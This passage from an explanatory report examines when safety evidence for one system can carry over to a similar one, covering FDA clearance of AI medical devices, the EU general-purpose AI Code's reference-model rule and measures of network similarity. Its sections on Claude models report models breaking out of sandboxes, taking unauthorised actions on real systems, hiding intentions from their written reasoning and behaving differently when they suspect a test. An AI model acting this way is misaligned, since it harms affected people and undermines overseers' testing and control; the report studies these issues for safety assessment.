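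The researchers also checked whether each device's public summary reported any clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers.

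Lee, Kramer and colleagues report that 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because roughly half of the AI devices had been on the market for less than three years and had not had time for a late recall, whereas the comparison figure came from devices authorised between 2008 and 2017. But early recalls still seem common after allowing for the short follow-up. Manufacturers recall an estimated 3.4 per cent of AI devices in the first year and another 4.8 per cent over the next four years.

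The link between recalls and missing validation is less certain. Among 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024, those without information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a large difference or none.

A recall shows that a manufacturer found a problem serious enough to correct in devices already sold, but the problem may have nothing to do with the network. Muehlematter and colleagues thought that only a few recalls in the chains they studied might have affected the AI. The recall counts also leave out software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls. A network that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because nobody compares its output with what happened to the patients. Large companies may have more recalls partly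 because they have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them.

Even a perfect count of recalls would be little help in assessing the equivalence judgement itself, because only 54 of the AI devices in AuntMinnie's count took a route other than equivalence. At a recall rate of 6.3 per cent, one would expect three or four recalls among them, too few for a useful comparison. A better study would compare devices of similar risk to see whether those with distant predicates have more diagnostic errors than those with close ones. That would require a reliable measure of errors in use, which recalls don't provide.

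### Retraining under a plan agreed in advance

The 510(k) process assumes that a device stays much the same after clearance, and a significant change generally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

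The FDA's current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to review
- a protocol for making them, which covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

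A plan for the X-ray network might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every six months on images from two more types of machine, with the same architecture and intended use. The manufacturer would test each version on images that the developers had never seen, and could release it only if sensitivity was at least 92 per cent overall and at least 90 per cent on each type of machine. Using the network on children would be outside the plan and require a new submission.

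Under such a plan, the retrained network gets no credit for resembling the old one, because every version has to pass the tests itself. Only the FDA's agreement on which tests are adequate carries over. This is close to re-assuring only what changed, except that the change analysis is done before anyone knows the new weights. The main weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests and judges the results, and the FDA doesn't review them before release.

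Whether drift is possible depends on the pass mark. If the plan required each version to be no more than 0.5 points worse than the one before, monthly retraining could produce in ten months the loss that would take a chain of predicates 22 years. Fixed limits, as in the X-ray example, prevent this. To guard against drift between products, the 2022 law also requires a device whose predicate has a change plan to be compared with the version of the predicate that the FDA reviewed, not a later version produced under the plan.

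Most manufacturers still don't use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17 per cent). IntuitionLabs reports 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025 (10 per cent). The two counts use different methods, so the lower figure for 2025 doesn't prove a decline, but there is no sign of rapid growth either.

### The same weights in other hospitals

The devices discussed so far were new or altered. The sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, shows what can happen when a model is moved to a different hospital with its weights unchanged. The model scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it as part of Epic's software. It had not gone through 510(k), so its history is evidence about moving a network, not about the FDA's judgement.

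*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

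Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at the alert threshold the researchers examined. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Since it caught about a third of the 7 per cent with sepsis, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

Epic disputed the study, and part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. One of the researchers said in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what counts as a correct prediction. A developer who applies evidence from one site to another has to check for both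 changes.

A later study separates them better, because the same researchers evaluated the model at several hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes how they used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's performance varied between hospitals, and IHPI's account of the same research adds that it was worse at those with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions at once, and more patients with cancer. Nine hospitals are too few to tell which of these factors matters most, but a hospital can check all three before it relies on another hospital's experience.

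The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals' patients. It also gives each hospital its own weights, so a good result at one hospital is evidence about Epic's training process rather than about the network another hospital will use.

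### The dispute over the route

Manufacturers and their lawyers defend 510(k) mainly by arguing that it is proportionate to the risk. According to Shapiro, about 98 per cent of all devices that need review before sale take this route, and most have only moderate risk. It is also faster. For AI devices authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found a median of 151 days from submission to clearance, compared with 372 days for De Novo. The FDA adds that devices cleared by equivalence are still scrutinised. In AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency states that the listed devices have had "a focused review" of their overall safety and effectiveness.

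Some in the industry want less review. In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. According to the American College of Radiology, a manufacturer with at least one cleared device of this type could launch similar ones without a 510(k), within limits, if it monitored them after release. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the argument that the American route is "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI".

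The petition relied on a developer's track record, which could be as short as one product. The FDA rejected it on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that one clearance doesn't show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes its future devices will need, or even that it will follow the same processes again. The FDA also had evidence from its own files. For one type of detection or diagnosis software, it had put every device it cleared over several years on hold during review, in each case partly because of deficient test methods or results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product on the market.

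That is unusually direct evidence about track records, though it concerns applications rather than accidents. A hold may mean only that the reviewers wanted a better test, and all of these devices eventually passed. Still, the holds suggest that experienced manufacturers often submit inadequate evidence the first time, and that they would have had less reason to improve it if nobody had checked.

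The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice when a device got worse. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Monitoring after release can therefore take a long time to reveal a fault, and patients are at risk until it does.

Critics of the route want more evidence before or soon after clearance. *Beyond the Black Box* calls for manufacturers to be more open about how they label their training images, since none of the 98 devices' summaries included the instructions given to the people who labelled them. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI for heart scans, points out that clearance doesn't establish clinical benefit, or even that two cleared devices give comparable measurements. In a university news release that Optometry Times (2025) quoted, Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote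 the recall study, called for either proper human studies first or approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the device works. An expiring approval would suit a retrained network fairly well. The manufacturer could start with the old network's record and a modest set of new tests, but would have to replace that record with the new network's own results by a fixed date.

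## Judging similarity between general-purpose AI models

A network that reads X-rays has one intended use, so a regulator can hold that use fixed when comparing the network with its predecessor. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and software agents, do many different jobs, and their developers replace them quickly. Anthropic, for example, introduced new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026. Still, the European Union has written criteria for when one general-purpose model counts as safe because it resembles another.

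### The European rule

The rule is in an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", and a provider can sign the Code to show that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office would start enforcing the rules for these models on August 2, 2026.

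The rule works one risk at a time. The Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model may be a "safe reference model" for one of these and not for another. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Its provider either put it on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, or completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report on the model.
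2. The signatory has enough visibility into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (such as the tools and access it has) and safety mitigations. The Code assumes this for any model that the signatory developed itself, and for any other model if the signatory has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
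3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A second model may count as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if it meets three more:

1. After identifying the second model's risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which it could cause this kind of harm.
2. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
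3. The signatory knows of no difference in characteristics (the same list as before) that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its information about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

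The exemptions mostly concern outside scrutiny. For a model that qualifies, the signatory need not have independent experts evaluate the risk in question, give such experts free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also need not update that report every six months. A signatory whose models all qualify need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either. The signatory must still evaluate the model internally, put mitigations in place, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a justification of how both models meet their conditions.

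The rule is meant to keep the work of assessment proportionate. The Code's preamble states that signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Without the rule, a developer that releases a large model together with a smaller, cheaper version would need outside experts to check the small one for dangerous knowledge that the large one has more of. Such experts may be hard to find, and the Code has a separate exemption for signatories who search early and can't find any. The number of models may also grow quickly. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, the chairs who led the drafting say they had 5 to 15 providers in mind. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

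The first condition for a reference model is looser than its equivalent in European rail law, which requires that authorities would still approve the old system today. A model already on sale in July 2025 can be a reference without any assessment under the Code, unless there are grounds to think it unsafe. It is unclear whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the next reference. If it could, the minor gains that the rule disregards could add up over successive models, as small losses can along a chain of predicate medical devices. It probably can't, because the six-month clause describes the skipped work as part of the full assessment, which a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed.

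No provider seems to have announced using the rule, but its use would be hard to detect, because a signatory justifies it in a report to the AI Office and then doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in a template for companies drafting their safety frameworks. The Commission's page on the Code mentions no amendments. The chairs had asked for regular reviews, for instance every two years.

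### Capability and propensity

The benchmark condition makes most sense for risks that depend on what a model *can* do. If a small model is less capable in chemistry than a large one whose risk is acceptable, it can give less help to someone trying to make a poison. Even here, the tests have to bring out the model's full ability, because weak testing of the new model lowers its score and makes it look safer. Deliberate underperformance has the same effect, and the Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms on purpose. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out abilities, a requirement that is hard to meet with a light-weight benchmark.

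Lower ability doesn't imply a weaker tendency to misbehave. A less capable software agent may be more inclined to delete files that its user told it to leave alone, or to use a password it happens to find. Loss of control depends on both how often an agent misbehaves and how much damage it could do when it does, and its capability scores put a limit only on the damage.

The third condition covers propensities, but only *known* differences in them. A signatory that has never measured how often either model oversteps its instructions knows of no difference between them. The Code separately requires signatories to evaluate their models by methods suited to each risk and to allow for missing information in the safety margin. The AI Office could reasonably read these provisions as requiring tests of behaviour on both models. However, the text explicitly mentions such a comparison only for benchmark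 scores, and its remark about minor increases "in capabilities" suggests the drafters had capability benchmarks in mind.

### What Anthropic infers from earlier models

The European rule is of little use for a new flagship model, because such a model will normally score higher than its predecessor. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, although the two came out only ten weeks apart. Developers also reason from earlier models in these cases, but less formally.

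*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1 and to future models within a stated "scope of applicability". Anthropic invited METR to review the report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the extension. METR relied partly on unpublished details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. To compare Opus 4 with an earlier model, it had estimates of "effective compute", meaning how much computing the same performance would take if algorithms had not improved. It could not verify those estimates directly.

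The review also gave reason to doubt the Code's assumption that developers have enough visibility into their own models, since a developer can evidently be wrong about its own training process even while preparing a document about it. METR asked how much Anthropic's training had put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before answering, because such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

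By February 2026, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid "difficult and subjective assessments". Opus 4.6 met that criterion and got its own report, but one of its arguments still relied on similarity to Opus 4.5. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 "sufficiently similar to Claude Opus 4.5 in its training and its capabilities" that it was very unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of its own.

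METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be large enough that "we can't draw strong alignment assurance from Opus 4.5's behaviors". METR classed this as a minor issue and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low. It was more concerned that the main evidence for an upper limit on Opus 4.6's autonomous capabilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which it did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. This also weakens the similarity argument, because half of that argument was that the two models had similar capabilities.

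METR mostly agreed that the conclusion would hold for other models within the report's scope, but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another company might have weaker safeguards, which would give the same model better opportunities for sabotage. The scope of such a report should therefore specify operating conditions as well as features of the model.

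METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This service record belongs to the new model itself, so it doesn't have to be transferred, but it depends on somebody noticing incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered this only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Because the incident happened in testing, it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use. But for some seven months, anyone treating Opus 4.6 as a reference model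 would have been relying on an incomplete record. The six months that the Code allows for replacing a discredited reference would be added to such a delay. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives earlier models a formal place in the argument. It claims that unknown, severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and supports this in four ways:

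| Source of evidence | How likely the misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately adverse training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes actually used | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

Anthropic thus draws a stronger conclusion from its earlier models than from its knowledge of how it trained the new ones. The four sources aren't independent, though. The earlier models may have had faults that testing missed, and a new assessment using similar methods might well miss them too. Anthropic also lists as one of the report's limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would directly weaken the inference from earlier models.

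In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their outside review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic then carried the rating over to later models. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) stated that the overall assessment "remains" low, as in the August report. When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the model's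 alignment risk update as a "delta", meaning an account of changes since the last assessment.

This is partial re-assurance in practice, and it applied evidence of problems, as well as evidence of safety, from one model to another. The Code has a similar mechanism. It lists a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a model's report, and its definition of similar models includes reference models. A signatory that relies on its model's similarity to a reference model therefore also has to reconsider its own model if the reference model has a serious incident or near miss.

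### How far models from one developer differ

The clearest figures on behaviour come from Anthropic's test of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

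The more capable Mythos model was thus about twelve times less likely to overstep. If the order had been reversed, with Mythos 5.2 as the reference and a model like Mythos 5 as the new release, the new model would probably have met the benchmark condition because it would have scored lower. It would have failed the condition on known differences, but only if the developer had run a test like this one on both models.

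The models' names would also have been a poor guide to how similarly they behaved. Mythos 5.2 behaved very differently from Mythos 5, which is in the same product line, and almost the same as Opus 5.5, which is in a different one. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 came out seven weeks apart, so they may share recent changes in training, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Comparing even closely related models can give mixed results, as Opus 5.5 shows. Anthropic found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. It could plausibly have passed the Code's test for that risk. In cybersecurity, it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every evaluation Anthropic reported, so it would have passed only if the gains were immaterial. In long conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons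 better than before, but surveillance and influence operations worse. When tested as a software agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

Two products with identical weights can also need separate consideration. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The Code's comparisons accordingly concern a single version of a model. The Code lists the number of users among the sources of risk, and Fable has far more users than Mythos, so it may not be the safer of the two despite its strict safeguards.

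Models from one developer share faults, much as they tend to share wrong answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces this incident and the earlier ones partly to two alignment problems that the company had described in previous system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The earlier models' behaviour was therefore reasonable evidence of what might go wrong, but the sandbox figures suggest that it would have been a poor basis for predicting how often.

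### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons rely on a model behaving in tests as it does in use. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic accepts this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

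A short calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test scenarios that a model treats as tests, and let r₁ and r₂ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't treat them that way. The test measures

r = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

but the rate that matters for real use is closer to r₂. In the worst case the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so r₁ is zero and r₂ is r/(1 − s). With the 3.1 per cent from the sandbox test and an s of 43 per cent, r₂ would be 5.4 per cent, still far below Mythos 5's 39. With an s of 96 per cent it would be 78 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 could be the worse of the two.

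The worst case is an upper limit and probably far from the truth. The 96 per cent comes from a different test, and considering that a scenario *might* be an evaluation is much weaker than changing one's behaviour because of it. The 43 per cent is closer to the quantity in the formula. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes it from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives it as the share of audit transcripts in which a judging model linked signs of test awareness inside the network to a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. If awareness suppresses misbehaviour, a more aware successor will look safer than its predecessor even when nothing else has changed.

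Awareness could also make the test overstate the danger. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may do things that it would not do to real systems, and r₁ would then be higher than r₂. Some of Mythos 5's 39 per cent might be of this kind. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, without which nobody can correct the comparison.

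METR had raised a related concern about Opus 4 in 2025. A model might learn during training to recognise tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning. METR was less worried than it might have been, partly because of its experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. Limited capabilities become a weaker reason with each more capable model, and the value of experience with previous models depends on how well earlier tests reflected their real behaviour.

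## What a similarity assessment should include

Existing rules each cover part of what an assessor has to compare. The European rail conditions cover functions, interfaces and surroundings but nothing inside the system, while the EU Code for general-purpose models adds architecture and safeguards. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, treats a learned system as consisting of its training data, architecture, training settings, trained model and any later processing of outputs. An assessor also has to compare the system's job, surroundings and hardware, and the reference system's record, which makes eight items if the training settings and trained model count as one.

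If the two systems differ in one item, the old evidence no longer supports the claims that depend on that item, but it usually still supports some of the others. A change impact analysis can identify the affected claims.

| Item | What to compare | What a match supports | What should stop the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and hazards | Task, users, harmful errors, limits on each | Reusing the hazard analysis and requirements | A new task, or a new way to cause harm |
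| Operating conditions | Kinds of input and how common each is | Reusing the test plan | Inputs that the old system never met, or no record of what it met |
| Training data | Sources, labels, known gaps | Expecting similar blind spots | Unknown sources, or test cases that leaked into training |
| Architecture | Layers, size and form of inputs and outputs | Expecting similar average accuracy | Less detail in the input than the task needs |
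| Training process and tools | Code, settings, starting weights, how the developer chose the final network | A better prior, and much more if most weights stay the same | Changes that nobody logged |
| Hardware and precision | Processor, number format, compression | Reusing checks on speed and connections | Tests in one number format, use in another |
| Surrounding safety mechanisms | Human review, alarms, thresholds | Reusing evidence about those mechanisms | Removing one, or leaving one tuned to the old outputs |
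| Record and known faults | Cases handled, incidents, how people found failures | A list of tests to repeat, and a modest prior | No method by which anyone would have noticed failures |

### What to look for in each item

A comparison of functions has to be more specific than the product description. Burton gives the example of the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road", which leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away the network must detect one, and how many wrong answers in a row the system can tolerate. The comparison should give particular attention to new categories. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), updated classifiers are most likely to get previously correct cases wrong when they have to learn extra categories. If a tool that detects tumours is extended to detect fractures, it therefore needs new evidence about tumours.

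For operating conditions, the assessor needs to know how often each kind of input occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the chance of a wrong answer in each, and count each region in proportion to how often inputs fall in it. Suppose a network misses 0.5 per cent of tumours in sharp images and 5 per cent in blurred ones. It would miss 0.59 per cent overall in a clinic where 2 per cent of tumour images are blurred, and 1.4 per cent in a clinic where 20 per cent are. If the network's weights haven't changed, the developer can recalculate the overall miss rate for a new clinic without new tests. After retraining, the developer has to measure both miss rates again.

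Matching training data and architecture supports expectations about the new network, but not much more. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of 53 similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that changing a single training example can lead to substantial differences in behaviour. A different architecture doesn't prove that the new network will have different faults either. Goel and colleagues found that switching to an unusual architecture may not be enough to make language models' mistakes more diverse. The architectural change most likely to matter for safety is one that limits the information the network receives. For example, if the new network shrinks each X-ray to a quarter of its former width, small tumours may be lost before the image reaches the first layer.

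Starting weights are the most important part of the training process to compare, since a network that keeps most of its predecessor's weights tends to keep much of its behaviour. The assessor should also ask how many networks the developer trained before choosing one. If the old network was the best of twenty and the new one is a first attempt, the processes differ even though the code and settings match. Some system owners can't answer these questions. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a language model without notice, and an owner who doesn't know when the weights changed can't tell which version a piece of evidence describes.

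Numerical precision can change a decision even when the weights are nominally the same. Suppose a tool marks an image if its score is above 0.5. It would mark an image that scores 0.501, but a chip that stores scores in steps of 1/256 rounds that score to exactly 0.5, so the tool leaves the image unmarked. The developer can check for this by running a few thousand images in both number formats and counting the decisions that change.

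Safety mechanisms around the network may stop working properly when the network changes, even if the mechanisms themselves are unchanged. Burton wants a network's stated confidence to match its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the objects it detects with a confidence of 0.8 are really there. Suppose a hospital sends a second doctor every image on which the network is less than 90 per cent confident. If the retrained network is more confident when it is wrong, fewer of its mistakes will reach the second doctor. Claiming a match on this item therefore requires testing the old mechanism with the new network's outputs.

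### Agreement and errors

The eight items describe how the two systems were built and where they operate. Once the new network exists, the assessor can also measure how similar the two networks are. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare the values inside the layers.

The simplest functional measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. Klabunde and colleagues note that 5 per cent disagreement is low for a hard task with many possible answers and high for an easy yes-or-no task. Two networks that are both usually right can't disagree often.

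Suppose an old and a new network each examine 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a tumour. Each gives the right answer for 950, misses 10 tumours and raises 40 false alarms. Their accuracy, miss rate and false alarm rate are identical, but their errors are not:

| X-rays | Both right | Only old right | Only new right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a tumour | 84 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 900 without | 846 | 14 | 14 | 26 |

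The networks disagree on 40 images, or 4 per cent. A common refinement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each network marks 130 of the 1,000 images, so we would expect them to agree on 77.4 per cent of images by chance (0.13² + 0.87²). They actually agree on 96 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Despite this high agreement, the old network finds six of the ten tumours that the new one misses.

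Another correction divides the disagreement by one network's error rate, which gives 4/5, or 0.8. The figure would be 1.9 if the two networks made their errors independently, so the errors are clearly related but far from the same. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using several measures, including ones that correct for chance and for error rates. They also warn that high agreement may only mean the test inputs were easy, since networks tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

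When there are more than two possible answers, the assessor should also look at *which* wrong answers the networks give. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their count of shared wrong answers treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to the truth. In a medical tool, some wrong answers are also far more dangerous than others.

### Negative flips

The six tumours that only the old network found are negative flips, cases the old network got right and the new one got wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. Two copies of the image network ResNet-152, trained from different starting weights, both had an accuracy of 78.3 per cent but differed on 10.4 per cent of images. Assuming the flips split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause a negative flip rate of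 5.2 per cent. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, with ResNet-152 caused a rate of about 3 per cent.

To judge whether a rate is high, Yan and colleagues divide it by the rate that independent errors would produce:

relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

In the X-ray example, the relative rate is 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.05), or 42 per cent. When Yan and colleagues retrained a small network with the same architecture and data, its error rate stayed at about 30 per cent, but 6.44 per cent of images were negative flips. That is a relative rate of 30 per cent.

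Adding a penalty during training whenever the new network's outputs departed from the old network's, with extra weight on examples that the old network got right, cut negative flips to 2.35 per cent. These are images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The overall error rate hardly changed, so the new network must also have corrected fewer of the old one's mistakes. The published figures imply that it corrected about 2.1 per cent of images, compared with 6.4 per cent without the penalty. Training for resemblance therefore preserves more of the old network's faults as well as more of its strengths.

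An assessor has to look for negative flips beyond borderline cases, because *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports that they sometimes affect images the network classified with high confidence. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a kind that ordinary tests don't show. The new network still classifies the original image correctly but misclassifies a slightly altered version that the old network got right. The developer therefore has to repeat tests on altered images as well as ordinary ones.

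### Likeness inside the networks

Researchers compare two networks' internal representations as well as their outputs, because comparing outputs can't show how the networks will handle untested inputs. The activations of networks trained from scratch don't correspond one to one, so centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used representational measures, takes the same set of inputs and compares which ones each network represents as similar.

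The researcher runs N inputs through both networks and records the values in one layer of each. S is an N × N table in which the entry Sᵢⱼ shows how alike inputs i and j are in the old network's layer. In the usual version, Sᵢⱼ is the sum of the products of the two inputs' corresponding values. T is the same kind of table for the new network. The researcher centres both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and calculates

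CKA = [sum of SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ] / √([sum of Sᵢⱼ²] × [sum of Tᵢⱼ²])

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. If each layer held only one value per input, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two networks' values.

High CKA scores are easy to overrate. CKA is the cosine of an angle between the two tables, and Klabunde and colleagues note that a cosine of 0.95 still means an angle of 18 degrees. Changing how a network represents a single input can also change the score a lot.

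Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much damage CKA can fail to detect. They deleted directions of variation from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 per cent of them before CKA showed a larger difference than it shows between models trained from two random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used this layer to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

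A low score doesn't prove that two networks behave differently either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output probabilities and still have dissimilar internal representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in simple linear networks, how well one network's internal values predicted another's depended mainly on whether those values were specific to the task, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

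### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

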